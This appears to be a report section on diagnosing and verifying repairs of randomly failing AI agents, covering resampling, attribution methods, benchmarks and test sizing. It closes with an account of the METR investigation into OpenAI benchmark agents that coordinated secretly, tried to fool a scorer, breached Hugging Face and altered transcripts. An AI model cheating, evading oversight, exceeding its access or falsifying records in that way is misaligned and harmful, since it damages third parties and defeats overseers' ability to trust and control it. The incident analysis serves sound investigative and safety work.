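Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, argues that improbable events can be explained as well as probable ones. His example is a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and 1 black one. The same mechanism produces both results, so it would be odd if we could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. He was objecting to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who required a statistical explanation to show that the event was highly probable. The same objection applies to people who say that a 4% event has no explanation beyond bad luck.

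Railton's example is an atom of uranium-238. Such atoms last about 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a given one decays in a given moment is tiny. To explain a decay, he derives a law giving the atom's probability of decay from the physics of the nucleus. He then states that the law applies to this atom and notes that it did decay, which leaves nothing more to explain if the physics is complete.

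The explanation of run 37 would have the same form. It would describe how the model came to give the project folder a 4% chance, show that run 37 was in that situation, and add that the 4% event happened. The first part would contain most of the explanation. Railton points out that a falling barometer lets us predict bad weather without explaining it. Similarly, the operator can use the count of 4 failures in 100 to predict next month's losses, but not to explain how the agent comes to choose the wrong folder.

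Railton also requires the stated probability to be true of the individual case. If uranium atoms came in two hidden types with different chances of decay, a law that gave all of them the average chance would be false, even if it predicted large samples well. Similarly, a company's average failure rate might be 4% when the rate on one machine in ten is 40%. Citing the 4% to explain a loss on one of those machines would misstate the chance of failure on that machine.

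### Why this run and not an identical one

Philosophers call an explanation contrastive if it shows why one thing happened *rather than* another. Lewis thinks chance events have causes but no contrastive explanation. On his view, we can say what caused the deletion in run 37, but nothing explains why the agent deleted the project folder rather than leaving it in place.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, argues that anyone who accepts explanations of events that were not bound to happen must accept contrastive explanations of them too. He calls accepting the first but not the second an untenable compromise. Others accept contrastive explanations only when the event that happened was the more probable one, which would rule out a contrastive explanation of the 4% deletion. Elzein, writing about free will, describes a significant controversy over whether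 contrastive explanations require determinism.

The philosophers are arguing about genuine chance, such as radioactive decay, so their dispute matters less for agents. Lewis distinguishes genuine chance from "counterfeit chance", where details too small to discover in advance determine the outcome. Most of the chance in an agent's run is counterfeit, because the server usually computes its random numbers from a seed and the rounding depends on which other requests share the batch. Railton also excludes processes that only appear random, so his scheme is useful as a guide to what an explanation of an agent's failure should contain, but it doesn't literally describe agents.

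The difference between run 37 and run 38 therefore usually has a true explanation. The software might have drawn 0.97 in one run and 0.41 in the other, with any number above 0.96 selecting the project folder. But this explanation is nearly useless for preventing the next failure. Unlike the hidden condition in Tyler, which led to a faulty check in the code, the number 0.97 doesn't lead to a fault. The generator is supposed to produce numbers above 0.96 in 4% of runs, and the problem is that the model makes those numbers select the project folder.

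### Redrawing a step

If the engineer sets aside the random draw, she can still ask which step of run 37 made the deletion likely. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a way to answer this by experiment. It treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of variables where each depends on earlier ones, so an investigator can change one and see what follows. For step $k$, the variables are the context the model decides from, the action it chooses, and the result the tool returns. At the end of the run, a user-supplied function scores the outcome between 0 and 1.

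The method lets the engineer intervene in five ways: redraw an action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the context, or switch to a different model from that step onward. After any of these, the agent makes all the later decisions again. Redrawing the action is the basis for finding the cause, because the agent decides again with nothing about it or its situation changed.

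To measure the effect of step $k$, the software resamples the run from that step many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded failure. The figures below are for an invented version of the disk task, in which the agent makes three decisions and the engineer resamples each one 50 times.

| Step redrawn | What the agent did at this step in the failed run | Failures in 50 continuations | Continuations that avoided the failure |
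|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed folders by age instead of size | 2 | 96% |
| 2 | Named the project folder as the one to remove | 18 | 64% |
| 3 | Issued the command to delete it | 50 | 0% |

Redrawing step 1 has the largest effect, but that does not show that step 1 caused the deletion. Redrawing the first step repeats the whole run, since the agent also makes steps 2 and 3 again. The agent fails in only 4% of reruns, so redrawing step 1 would have prevented the deletion 96% of the time even if step 1 had been a polite greeting.

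*Causal Agent Replay* handles this confound with a point-of-commitment rule, which places the cause at the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the table, this is step 2. Deciding again at step 2 or earlier could still save the folder, but after step 2 the agent deleted it every time. The paper's example is a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and then writes a confirmation. The point of commitment is the decision to obey, one step before the tool call that paid the refund.

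The rule identifies the last chance to avoid the failure, which isn't necessarily the only cause. In the table, the chance of deletion was 4% before the agent listed folders by age, 36% afterward, and about 100% once it named the project folder. If the agent lists folders by age in one run out of ten, the runs that list them by size must end in deletion only about 0.4% of the time for the overall rate to be 4%. Listing by age in step 1 therefore made deletion about eighty times as likely as listing by size would have, so it easily passes Lewis's test. If step 1 had been a greeting instead, the chance would have stayed at 4%, and redrawing step 2 would have given about 2 failures in 50 instead of 18. Step 1 might also be easier to change than step 2, since the engineer could have the tool always sort by size.

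The step that the rule selects also depends on how many continuations the engineer runs. Suppose that after naming the project folder, the model leaves it undeleted 1% of the time. With 50 redraws of step 3, there is a 61% chance that all of them will end in deletion, in which case the rule will select step 2. With 5,000 redraws, about 50 will leave the folder intact. That is enough to distinguish the effect from zero, so the rule will select step 3, although the agent has not changed. She could avoid this by deciding in advance how large an effect must be to count.

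### Failures that need two bad steps

Resampling one step at a time works badly when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose an agent deleted a folder with no backup because it misjudged the folder as unused and then skipped the check for a backup. It would not have deleted the folder without both mistakes. Each mistake independently has a probability of 0.3, so both occur in 9% of runs.

If the engineer keeps one mistake as recorded and redraws the other step, the failure probability falls from 1 to 0.3, so each mistake appears to account for 0.7. These add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91, from 1 to 0.09. If she instead starts with both steps redrawn and restores one mistake, the probability rises from 0.09 to 0.3. Each mistake then appears to account for 0.21, and the two together for less than half of the total effect.

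*Causal Agent Replay* resolves this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. The software considers the steps in every order, adds them one by one to the set held as recorded, and averages how much each raises the probability of failure. With two steps there are two orders. If $v$ is the failure probability with the listed steps held as recorded, then the share of step 1 is

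$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455$$

Step 2 has the same share, and the two add up to exactly 0.91. In a simulated test with this total, the method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and nearly zero for a third step that had no influence. The estimates added up to 0.909.

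Because the failure needs both mistakes, repairing a step with a share of one half would remove all of the failures here, not half of them. The calculation can also force the agent into steps that make little sense. If the redrawn first step produces the conclusion that the folder is in use, holding the second step as recorded makes the agent proceed as if the folder were not in use.

The number of continuations needed doubles with each added step. A ten-step run has 1,024 possible sets of steps to hold, so at 50 continuations per set, the engineer would need 51,200. The software therefore samples some of the orders and stops at a set limit.

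The paper validates both methods only on synthetic models with planted causes. In one, the second of three steps was decisive, and the point-of-commitment rule found it. These tests show that the arithmetic works, but not that the methods find the right step in a real agent's run, where nobody knows the answer in advance. The demonstrations use simulated tools, and real tools with side effects are outside the method's scope.

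### Redrawing the reasoning

The engineer can apply the same method within a step, to the sentences a model writes before it acts. Suppose the model in the failed run wrote, "Nobody has opened the project folder for weeks," and then decided to delete the folder. The engineer keeps the text through that sentence and has the model continue from there 100 times. It deletes the folder in 40 of them. She then cuts the text just before the sentence and has the model continue another 100 times. This time it deletes the folder in only 4, so the sentence seems to have raised the chance of deletion tenfold.

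That comparison understates the remark's effect if some of the new continuations make the same remark in other words. Suppose 8 of the 100 do, and 3 of those delete the folder. Only 1 of the 92 that never make the remark deletes the folder, so the better comparison is between 40% and about 1%. The model may also make the remark a few sentences later, so she has to check the whole continuation, not only the sentence she redrew.

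This experiment tests whether a sentence influences what the model does next, but it can't establish that the sentence accurately describes why the model does it. The model might already favor the project folder because of its size, and the remark about weeks might only make it more likely to act on that preference. The same caution applies when someone asks an agent afterward to explain its own failure.

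### Holding the random draw fixed

Redrawing a step shows the engineer how often each outcome occurs. To find out whether a different instruction would have saved the folder in run 37 itself, she needs to change the instruction and hold the randomness fixed. She first has to decide what holding it fixed means, and the obvious choice can mislead her.

Suppose the model can pick the cache, the project folder or the photos folder. The software lays their probabilities end to end as segments between 0 and 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the option whose segment contains it. The engineer adds a sentence to the instructions, which changes the probabilities.

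| Option | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | 90% (0 to 0.90) | 92% (0 to 0.92) |
| Project folder | 4% (0.90 to 0.94) | 5% (0.92 to 0.97) |
| Photos folder | 6% (0.94 to 1) | 3% (0.97 to 1) |

The new sentence made the agent more likely to delete the project folder. But with a draw of 0.91, the agent deletes the project folder before the change and the cache after it, so the sentence appears to have saved the folder. The result changed only because of the order in which the software laid out the options.

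The Gumbel-max method avoids this particular mistake. It gives each option its own random number $g_i$, adds it to the logarithm of the option's probability, and picks the option with the highest total:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \,(\ln p_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. Over many draws, the method picks each option with exactly its probability $p_i$. If the project folder had the highest total before the change, it still does afterward, because the log of its probability rises by 0.22, while the cache's rises by 0.02 and the photos folder's falls.

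An engineer who has the model's probabilities can use this method without the original random numbers. She generates many sets of $g_i$, keeps those that lead to the recorded choice, and applies them to the new probabilities. In the original two-option example, suppose a new instruction lowers the chance of deleting the project folder from 4% to 2%. Half of the sets that led to the deletion before will still lead to it. She can conclude that the instruction would have saved the folder in about half of the runs like run 37, but she can't tell whether run 37 was one of them.

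Even this depends on an assumption about how the server samples. Both ways of sampling produce the same rates, so no number of runs can show which of them gives the right answer for a single run. If the server used the end-to-end method, then with a draw of 0.91 the first change would have saved the project folder in that run, even though it was a bad change. In practice, once two continuations differ in wording or length, it is also unclear which random number in one corresponds to which in the other. *Causal Agent Replay* mentions shared random numbers as a possible refinement but leaves them out because they are hard to apply when contexts diverge.

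### Naming the step from the transcript

All of these experiments require continuing the run many times. Giving the transcript to a language model and asking which step caused the failure takes much less computation. Researchers score the model's answers by step accuracy, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines as the share of failed runs where the predicted step matches the one annotators chose. A looser version also accepts nearby steps.

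The 2025 Who&When benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs by multi-agent systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 came from automatically generated systems and 58 from a hand-built one called Magentic-One, and human experts agreed on the labels over several rounds. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that the best step accuracy on the benchmark is about 14%. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, cite 25.5% and 8.8% for its two parts. They add that later methods score higher, but that researchers disagree about how much of the gain is real.

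Microsoft's AgentRx (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the judging language model more information. It first writes rules that the run should obey, based on the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far. In one case, an agent reported that 11 T-shirt options were available, and AgentRx generated a rule to recount them from the tool's response. AgentRx then checks each step against the rules, logs the violations, and passes the log to the judging model, which names the first failure the agent did not recover from.

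Barke and colleagues tested it on 170 failed runs that people had labeled by hand, at 20 to 24 minutes per run. They report an average improvement of 75% over an adapted version of the Who&When method. A language model without the extra evidence is a more demanding comparison:

| Source of the failed runs | Median number of steps | Language model alone | AgentRx, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
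| Cloud incident response | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Nine other task types | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The best setting differed by source, so someone who had to choose one in advance would probably do a little worse. For cloud incidents, the best setting didn't use the logged violations at all. The short runs also helped raise the scores there, since a random guess among three steps is right a third of the time. For the long Magentic-One runs, AgentRx still named the wrong step almost two times out of three.

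Barke and colleagues describe a case in which a real violation led AgentRx to blame the wrong step. The agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work on that basis, but AgentRx blamed a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. The disk example would present a different problem. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* includes an example policy rule that an agent must not delete data without the user's confirmation. The disk agent would violate this rule in all 100 runs, including the 96 that cleared the cache. The violation may well be a general cause of lost folders, but it doesn't distinguish run 37 from the successful runs.

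A high score may also be weak evidence that a method can diagnose a failure. Naagarajan and Streif built a collection of failed customer-service runs and found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up although it could still have finished the task. No step in such a run made success impossible, so by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end.

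To find the failures that had a decisive step, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which even the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a change. On those 66, always naming the last step as the decisive one did little better than chance.

The label also depends on what "decisive" means. Under Barke and colleagues' definition, the decisive step in run 37 would probably be the line that named the project folder, because it was the first mistake the agent didn't recover from. Under Naagarajan and Streif's, it would be the deletion command, because until then the folder still existed and the agent could have cleared the cache instead. Under the point-of-commitment rule, it would be the line if the command always followed it, and the command if the model did something else after the line often enough for the experiment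 to detect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity with a benchmark that records several expert perspectives on each failure.

An engineer who can still run the agent can combine reading and redrawing. She can use either AgentRx or the language model alone to suggest a few suspicious steps, and then redraw only the steps around them. The basic AgentRx setting costs about 18 cents per run, and the language model alone costs about 5 cents. If the failure rate is the same just before and just after a suggested step, that step probably wasn't the cause, even if the explanation that came with it was convincing.

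## Telling a repair from a lucky rerun

An engineer decides that the remark about an unused folder led to the deletion in run 37, so she adds an instruction telling the agent not to judge folders by when someone last opened them. She reruns the task ten times, and the agent clears the cache every time. Without the new instruction, the agent would still produce ten clean runs about two times in three, so her result barely distinguishes a good fix from a useless one, though it would confirm a fix to an ordinary program.

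Programmers have made the same mistake with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests*, which covers six large Microsoft projects, found several cases where developers claimed to have fixed a flaky test but had not reduced how often it failed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that tests of agents can likewise pass on one run and fail on another when nobody has changed the system.

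### How many runs verify a repair

To show that her change lowered the failure rate, the engineer has to compare two rates, each estimated from a limited number of runs. Suppose she makes $n$ runs before the change and $n$ after it, with true failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The difference between the rates she observes has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

By the usual 5% standard, she accepts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for $n$ with rates of 4% and 1% gives

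$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0384 + 0.0099)}{0.03^2} \approx 421$$

| True change in the failure rate | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 40% to 10% | about 30 |
| 4% to 1% | about 420 |
| 4% to 2% | about 1,140 |
| 0.4% to 0.1% | about 4,300 |

Her original 100 runs don't help much. She could make 100 more with no failures, but if the change did nothing, all four failures would still fall in the first 100 about 6% of the time. The easiest way to save runs is to test the repair on disks where the failure is common. At a failure rate of 40%, about 30 runs with the repair and 30 without are enough, although she then knows only that the repair works on those disks.

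### Three reruns against one targeted repair

*Repair or Resample?*, an August 2026 study, tested whether methods for repairing agents achieve more than simply rerunning them. The researchers gave 200 web tasks to systems of cooperating agents built with three frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. Every system used the same model, deepseek-v4-flash, at temperature 0. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed.

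SymFail is a collection of labeled failed agent runs. Three annotators independently marked the earliest step in each run where a correctable error led to the failure. They assigned each error to one or more of four categories: breaking a constraint of the task, repeating steps without progress, continuing despite an unresolved problem such as a page that failed to load, and acting against the agent's own plan or evidence. A fourth annotator made the final decision. The first three all chose the same step in 74% of cases but agreed on the complete annotation in only 39%.

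The study's recording system, SymTrace, also stores which events in a run depended on which. To test a repair, it replays the run up to a chosen step, adds a repair instruction to the request at that step, sends the request to the live model, and lets the agents continue. A change in the outcome therefore can't come from different decisions before that step.

The researchers first used SymTrace without any repair to see how often failures recurred. A full rerun reproduced the failure 67.97% of the time, while replaying the run up to the failing step and then continuing live reproduced it 80.78% of the time. The replay reproduced the failure in all three attempts for 52% of cases, compared with 41% for full reruns.

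The gain was modest partly because most errors came early. In 71% of cases, the replay covered only two or three recorded events, and in those cases it beat a full rerun by about 10 percentage points. When it covered nine or more, the advantage was about 26 points. Outside conditions also changed between runs. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay.

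The researchers then compared six ways of repairing the failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
| Self-reflection: show the agents their failed answer and ask what went wrong | 3 | 4.29% |
| Critic agent: show the failed answer with standard advice to check the evidence | 3 | 3.73% |
| General advice at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| General advice at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
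| Specific advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

In the most successful method, fixed rules flag a step that shows signs of one of the four kinds of error, and a language model confirms or rejects the flag. SymTrace then repeats the step with an instruction that names the problem and cites evidence from the run. Neither self-reflection nor the critic agent did better than a plain rerun in any framework, so their feedback showed no benefit beyond that of the extra attempts.

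The researchers also reran 54 runs that had originally succeeded, three times each. Just over half of these reruns failed (85 of 162), and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed rerun. The study counted a failure as repaired after one accepted run, so some of those repairs would probably fail on a second run.

An accepted run may not contain a repair. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and none of the attempts obtained the weather observations. In both the self-reflection attempt and the attempt with a critic's advice, the agent replied that it could not determine the rate, which counted as a failure. In the plain rerun, the agent answered 30% and said that it was relying on general historical patterns. The automatic checker accepted this guess, so it counts as a repair.

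### How far to trust the comparison

The targeted method repaired 108 failures and plain reruns repaired 37. That gap is too large to be luck, and the targeted method came first in all three frameworks. It is less certain which particular failures the method repaired, because each got only one attempt. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes this problem in its own main experiment, which used the same statistical test for paired results. The test treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't measure how much outcomes would vary if the runs were repeated.

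The comparison also can't show that the benefit came from finding the right step, because the targeted method both chose the step and gave specific advice, while the random-step method did neither. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. To do so, they would have needed to try specific advice at a random step and general advice at the suspicious one.

The plain reruns were allowed three attempts per case and the interventions only one, but the reruns may not have received all their attempts. The log contains 1,021 model calls for the reruns and 1,328 for the single interventions. Since every unrepaired case was supposed to use all three attempts, there should have been more than 1,500 reruns. Either some calls weren't logged, or some reruns ended before they reached the model. The study counts framework errors as failed repairs, so crashes could have lowered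 the score for reruns. The reruns also weren't exact repeats, because the prompt to the agents included a note that an earlier attempt had failed or was uncertain.

Two of the researchers' four example failures came from an ordinary fault in the test setup, not from chance. The shopping site's address was an unfilled placeholder, so the agents could not reach the site, and no rerun could fix that. If many of the 536 failures share this fault, the low repair rate for reruns partly reflects broken tasks.

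An automated judge decided whether two failures were the same. People checked 72 of its decisions and confirmed five errors. In all five, the judge had missed a real reproduction, so the reproduction rates may be slightly low. It is unknown whether other models would behave the same way.

The 6.90% is also not a general estimate of how often a rerun succeeds by luck, because these systems failed 89% of their first runs. The disk agent fails 4% of the time, so a single rerun on a restored disk would appear to repair 96% of its failures. An engineer has to measure that baseline for her own agent and task.

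### Whether the diagnosis helped

Even a repair that clearly beats a rerun doesn't prove that the diagnosis behind it was correct. Aphale and Singh (*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, 2026) tested this with a language model that wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. They allowed up to five retries for each of 252 failed attempts. With no feedback, fresh programs recovered 68.3% of the failures. With short instructions matched to the type of failure, such as a rule to grasp the object at its center, the figure rose to 85.3%.

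They then gave the model instructions meant for a different type of failure, and it recovered 86.1%, the same as with one fixed set of instructions per task. The instructions helped because they were useful for the task in general. Matching them to the failure made no detectable difference, although the study could have missed a difference of about five points. Someone who had seen only the 68.3% and the 85.3% might well have credited the diagnosis for the improvement.

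DoVer (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a debugging system for cooperating agents, tests a diagnosis by editing a message or plan at the suspected step and running the task from there three times. It counts the diagnosis as validated if at least two runs succeed. If each run had a 30% chance of succeeding without the edit, a useless edit would pass this test 22% of the time. On three sets of failures, DoVer validated 15%, 16% and 35% of its diagnoses. The paper's main comparison doesn't include plain reruns from the same step, so it is hard to say how many of these diagnoses would have passed without the edit.

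Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, subtract the luck explicitly. They define the net gain of a repair at step $t$ as

$$R = p(\text{success} \mid h_t, a') - p(\text{success} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $a'$ replaces the original action $a_t$ in the same context $h_t$. To estimate $R$, an engineer resamples the run after each action. If the agent succeeds in 70% of continuations after the new action and 60% after the old one, the repair gets credit for 10 points, not 70.

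Liao and Liang compared ways of choosing among several possible repairs. Rules that accept a repair after one successful replay, or after two out of three, chose repairs with a success probability 0.23 to 0.58 lower than those chosen by ranking the deployed agent's own continuations. The model used for the test also mattered. In a simulated household, choosing repairs for a small model by watching a larger one lowered the success probability by 0.25. Using a newly fine-tuned version of the same small model to choose repairs for the old version lowered it by 0.55 to 0.60. An engineer who has verified a repair on one version of a model may therefore need to verify it again on the next.

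### Lowering the rate, blocking the action, and retrying

Some repairs need far fewer runs to verify than others. A new instruction or a different model can only make the agent choose the wrong folder less often, so the engineer needs the hundreds of runs calculated above.

She could instead have the harness refuse to delete any folder that isn't on a list of caches. The agent may still choose the project folder in 4% of runs, but that rate no longer matters for this harm. The guard is ordinary code, so one cut-point replay of run 37 shows whether it stops the recorded command. She still needs live runs to find out what the agent does after a refusal. It might delete the project folder some other way, or give up and leave the disk full.

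Retrying relies on a second attempt going better and doesn't change the failure rate of each attempt. If failures are independent, the disk agent fails twice in a row only 0.16% of the time. But the disk agent doesn't meet two of Gray's conditions for a retry, because it reports success even when it has failed, and nobody can undo the deletion. Aphale and Singh's simulator put every object back in place before each retry, which a real robot can't do after breaking a glass. They did not test recovery from the state that a failure leaves behind.

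Engineers can sometimes make a failure reversible so that a retry is possible. For example, the harness could move folders to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them. But this frees no space on a full disk until the 30 days are over, unless the holding area is on another machine.

### What else the change altered

When a programmer adds the missing quotation marks to the cleanup script, she can read the code and see which commands the edit affects. An instruction added to a prompt can affect every later decision the agent makes. If the disk agent is told to keep project folders, it might still make mistakes 4% of the time, but in the photos folder instead. Users would lose data as often as before, but a test that checked only the project folder would make the repair look perfect.

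Aphale and Singh saw a harmful side effect of their instructions, which told the robot to grasp objects at the center. This helped with lifting and stacking cubes, but another task required the robot to pick up a nut by its rim. On that task, the same approach recovered 82.5% of failures, compared with 97.5% for retries with no instructions.

A prompt change caused a similar problem in a released product. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions of its coding agent, Claude Code, to make it less wordy. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained about the agent's quality, Anthropic ran broader tests, found that the line had lowered quality by 3%, and removed it on April 20. Two other changes also affected quality that spring, and Anthropic says early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation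 in user feedback.

Testing could miss such a drop partly because detecting it takes many runs. If the success rate on a set of tasks fell from 80% to 77%, a team would need about 2,900 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Replacing the model to fix one failure can also introduce another. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared code written by several older models and found that GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo.

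### Regression tests by rate

Programmers guard against side effects with regression tests, which they rerun after every change. For a language-model system, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of cases that covers the main uses and every failure seen so far. The team runs the set whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change, and checks whether the outputs still meet the requirements, even if the wording differs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that teams should pin the model version where they can, so they decide when to update it.

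Each test case for an agent needs many runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a regression as a drop in success rate larger than a margin the team chooses in advance. Its tests return pass, fail or, when there are too few runs to tell, inconclusive. Ten clean runs of the disk agent would be inconclusive about whether its failure rate had fallen below 1%.

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall takes about 100 runs per case. That is about right for a fall from 90% to 80% if the team already knows the old rate exactly. If it has to measure both versions, it needs about 214 runs of each to keep the same error rates. Even at 100 runs per case, one check of 50 cases takes 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at his figure of $5 to $15 for a complex run.

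A sequential test reduces the number of runs needed by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the operator is confident that the old failure rate was 4% and wants to know whether a change has lowered it to 1%. She keeps a score that starts at 1. A clean run is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so she multiplies the score by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03. A failure is four times as likely at the higher rate, so she divides the score by 4. She accepts the repair if the score reaches 16 and rejects it if the score falls below 0.21. These limits give her roughly a 5% chance of accepting a useless change and a 20% chance of rejecting a real improvement.

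A tester can accept the repair after 91 clean runs in a row, or reject it after two failures in the first 40. She has to set both limits before she starts, because stopping whenever the results look good would lead her to accept more changes that don't work. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in his own experiments. Those 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each, so they were much simpler than the runs that make testing expensive.

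Large sets of cases also produce false alarms. With 50 cases and a 5% false alarm rate for each, a harmless change triggers 2.5 alarms on average. *CASPER* (2026) proposes judging regressions by groups of related cases instead of single ones. An operator could test the disk agent 25 times on each of 20 similar disks and compare the combined results of all 500 runs with the previous version's. However, the combined results can hide one disk on which the agent has become much worse.

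None of these savings makes very rare failures testable. Detecting a rise from 1 failure in 10,000 runs to 2 would take about 235,000 runs of each version. If such a rare failure would cause serious harm, a team would do better to block the action and test that the block works.

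## Investigating real incidents without a reproduction

Engineers can test a fix over hundreds of runs only if they can still run the agent and restore its environment. After a real incident, they may be unable to do either. The developer may have shut down the model, the data may be gone, and the victim is unlikely to allow a rerun on its servers. Investigators then have to work mainly from records.

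### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified vulnerability could not be used to break in.

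Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied their software packages, and about 1,200 agents eventually did so. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they tried to fool it. Between July 11 and July 13, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained internal credentials and downloaded private code.

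The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

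The investigators could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators had access to that model, but they used it to read transcripts. METR reports no attempt to rerun the agents, and neither does OpenAI in its technical report.

OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation. METR did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Transcripts alone could hardly have answered the last question.

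### Checking the record

The investigators first had to find out how much of the record they were missing. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

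For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. With this larger set, they also discovered that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, which made it hard to tell who had learned what from whom. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the surrounding ones. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off.

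Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent-sounding title, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately, though they noticed no cases of this.

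Some events remained unexplained even with nearly all of the record. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them, but does not know what it was.

### What was observed, inferred and tested

| Finding | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | Copy of the message board | Observed |
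| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts, sorted by a language model | Observed, with possible sorting errors |
| Most of them wanted information about the scorer | Recorded reasoning, tagged by a language model | Inferred |
| Impossible tasks led agents to cheat | Recorded reasoning and the tasks discussed on the board | Inferred |
| Training reinforced the behavior | OpenAI's review of earlier training runs | Inferred |
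| Artifactory had the flaws that agents exploited | OpenAI and Artifactory's developer reproduced them | Tested |
| OpenAI's production setup makes such behavior rarer | New evaluation built after the incident | Tested, but not by rerunning the incident |

The flaws in Artifactory suited the ordinary reproduce-and-fix method. OpenAI worked with JFrog, which develops the software, to reproduce them and check that the patches worked.

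The agents' motive is much less certain. A language model tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with multiple tags allowed per agent. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, it tagged about 60% with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or transcripts. METR did not have time to check these tags carefully.

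METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Rereading the transcripts may not settle the disagreement, because an agent could look for old transcripts for either purpose.

An experiment might settle whether the agents went after Hugging Face mainly because they were worried about the scorer. As METR understands OpenAI's setup, no scorer read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already generated. An investigator could tell a new group of agents this. If worry about the scorer was the main reason, most of them should submit their flags and stop instead of going after Hugging Face.

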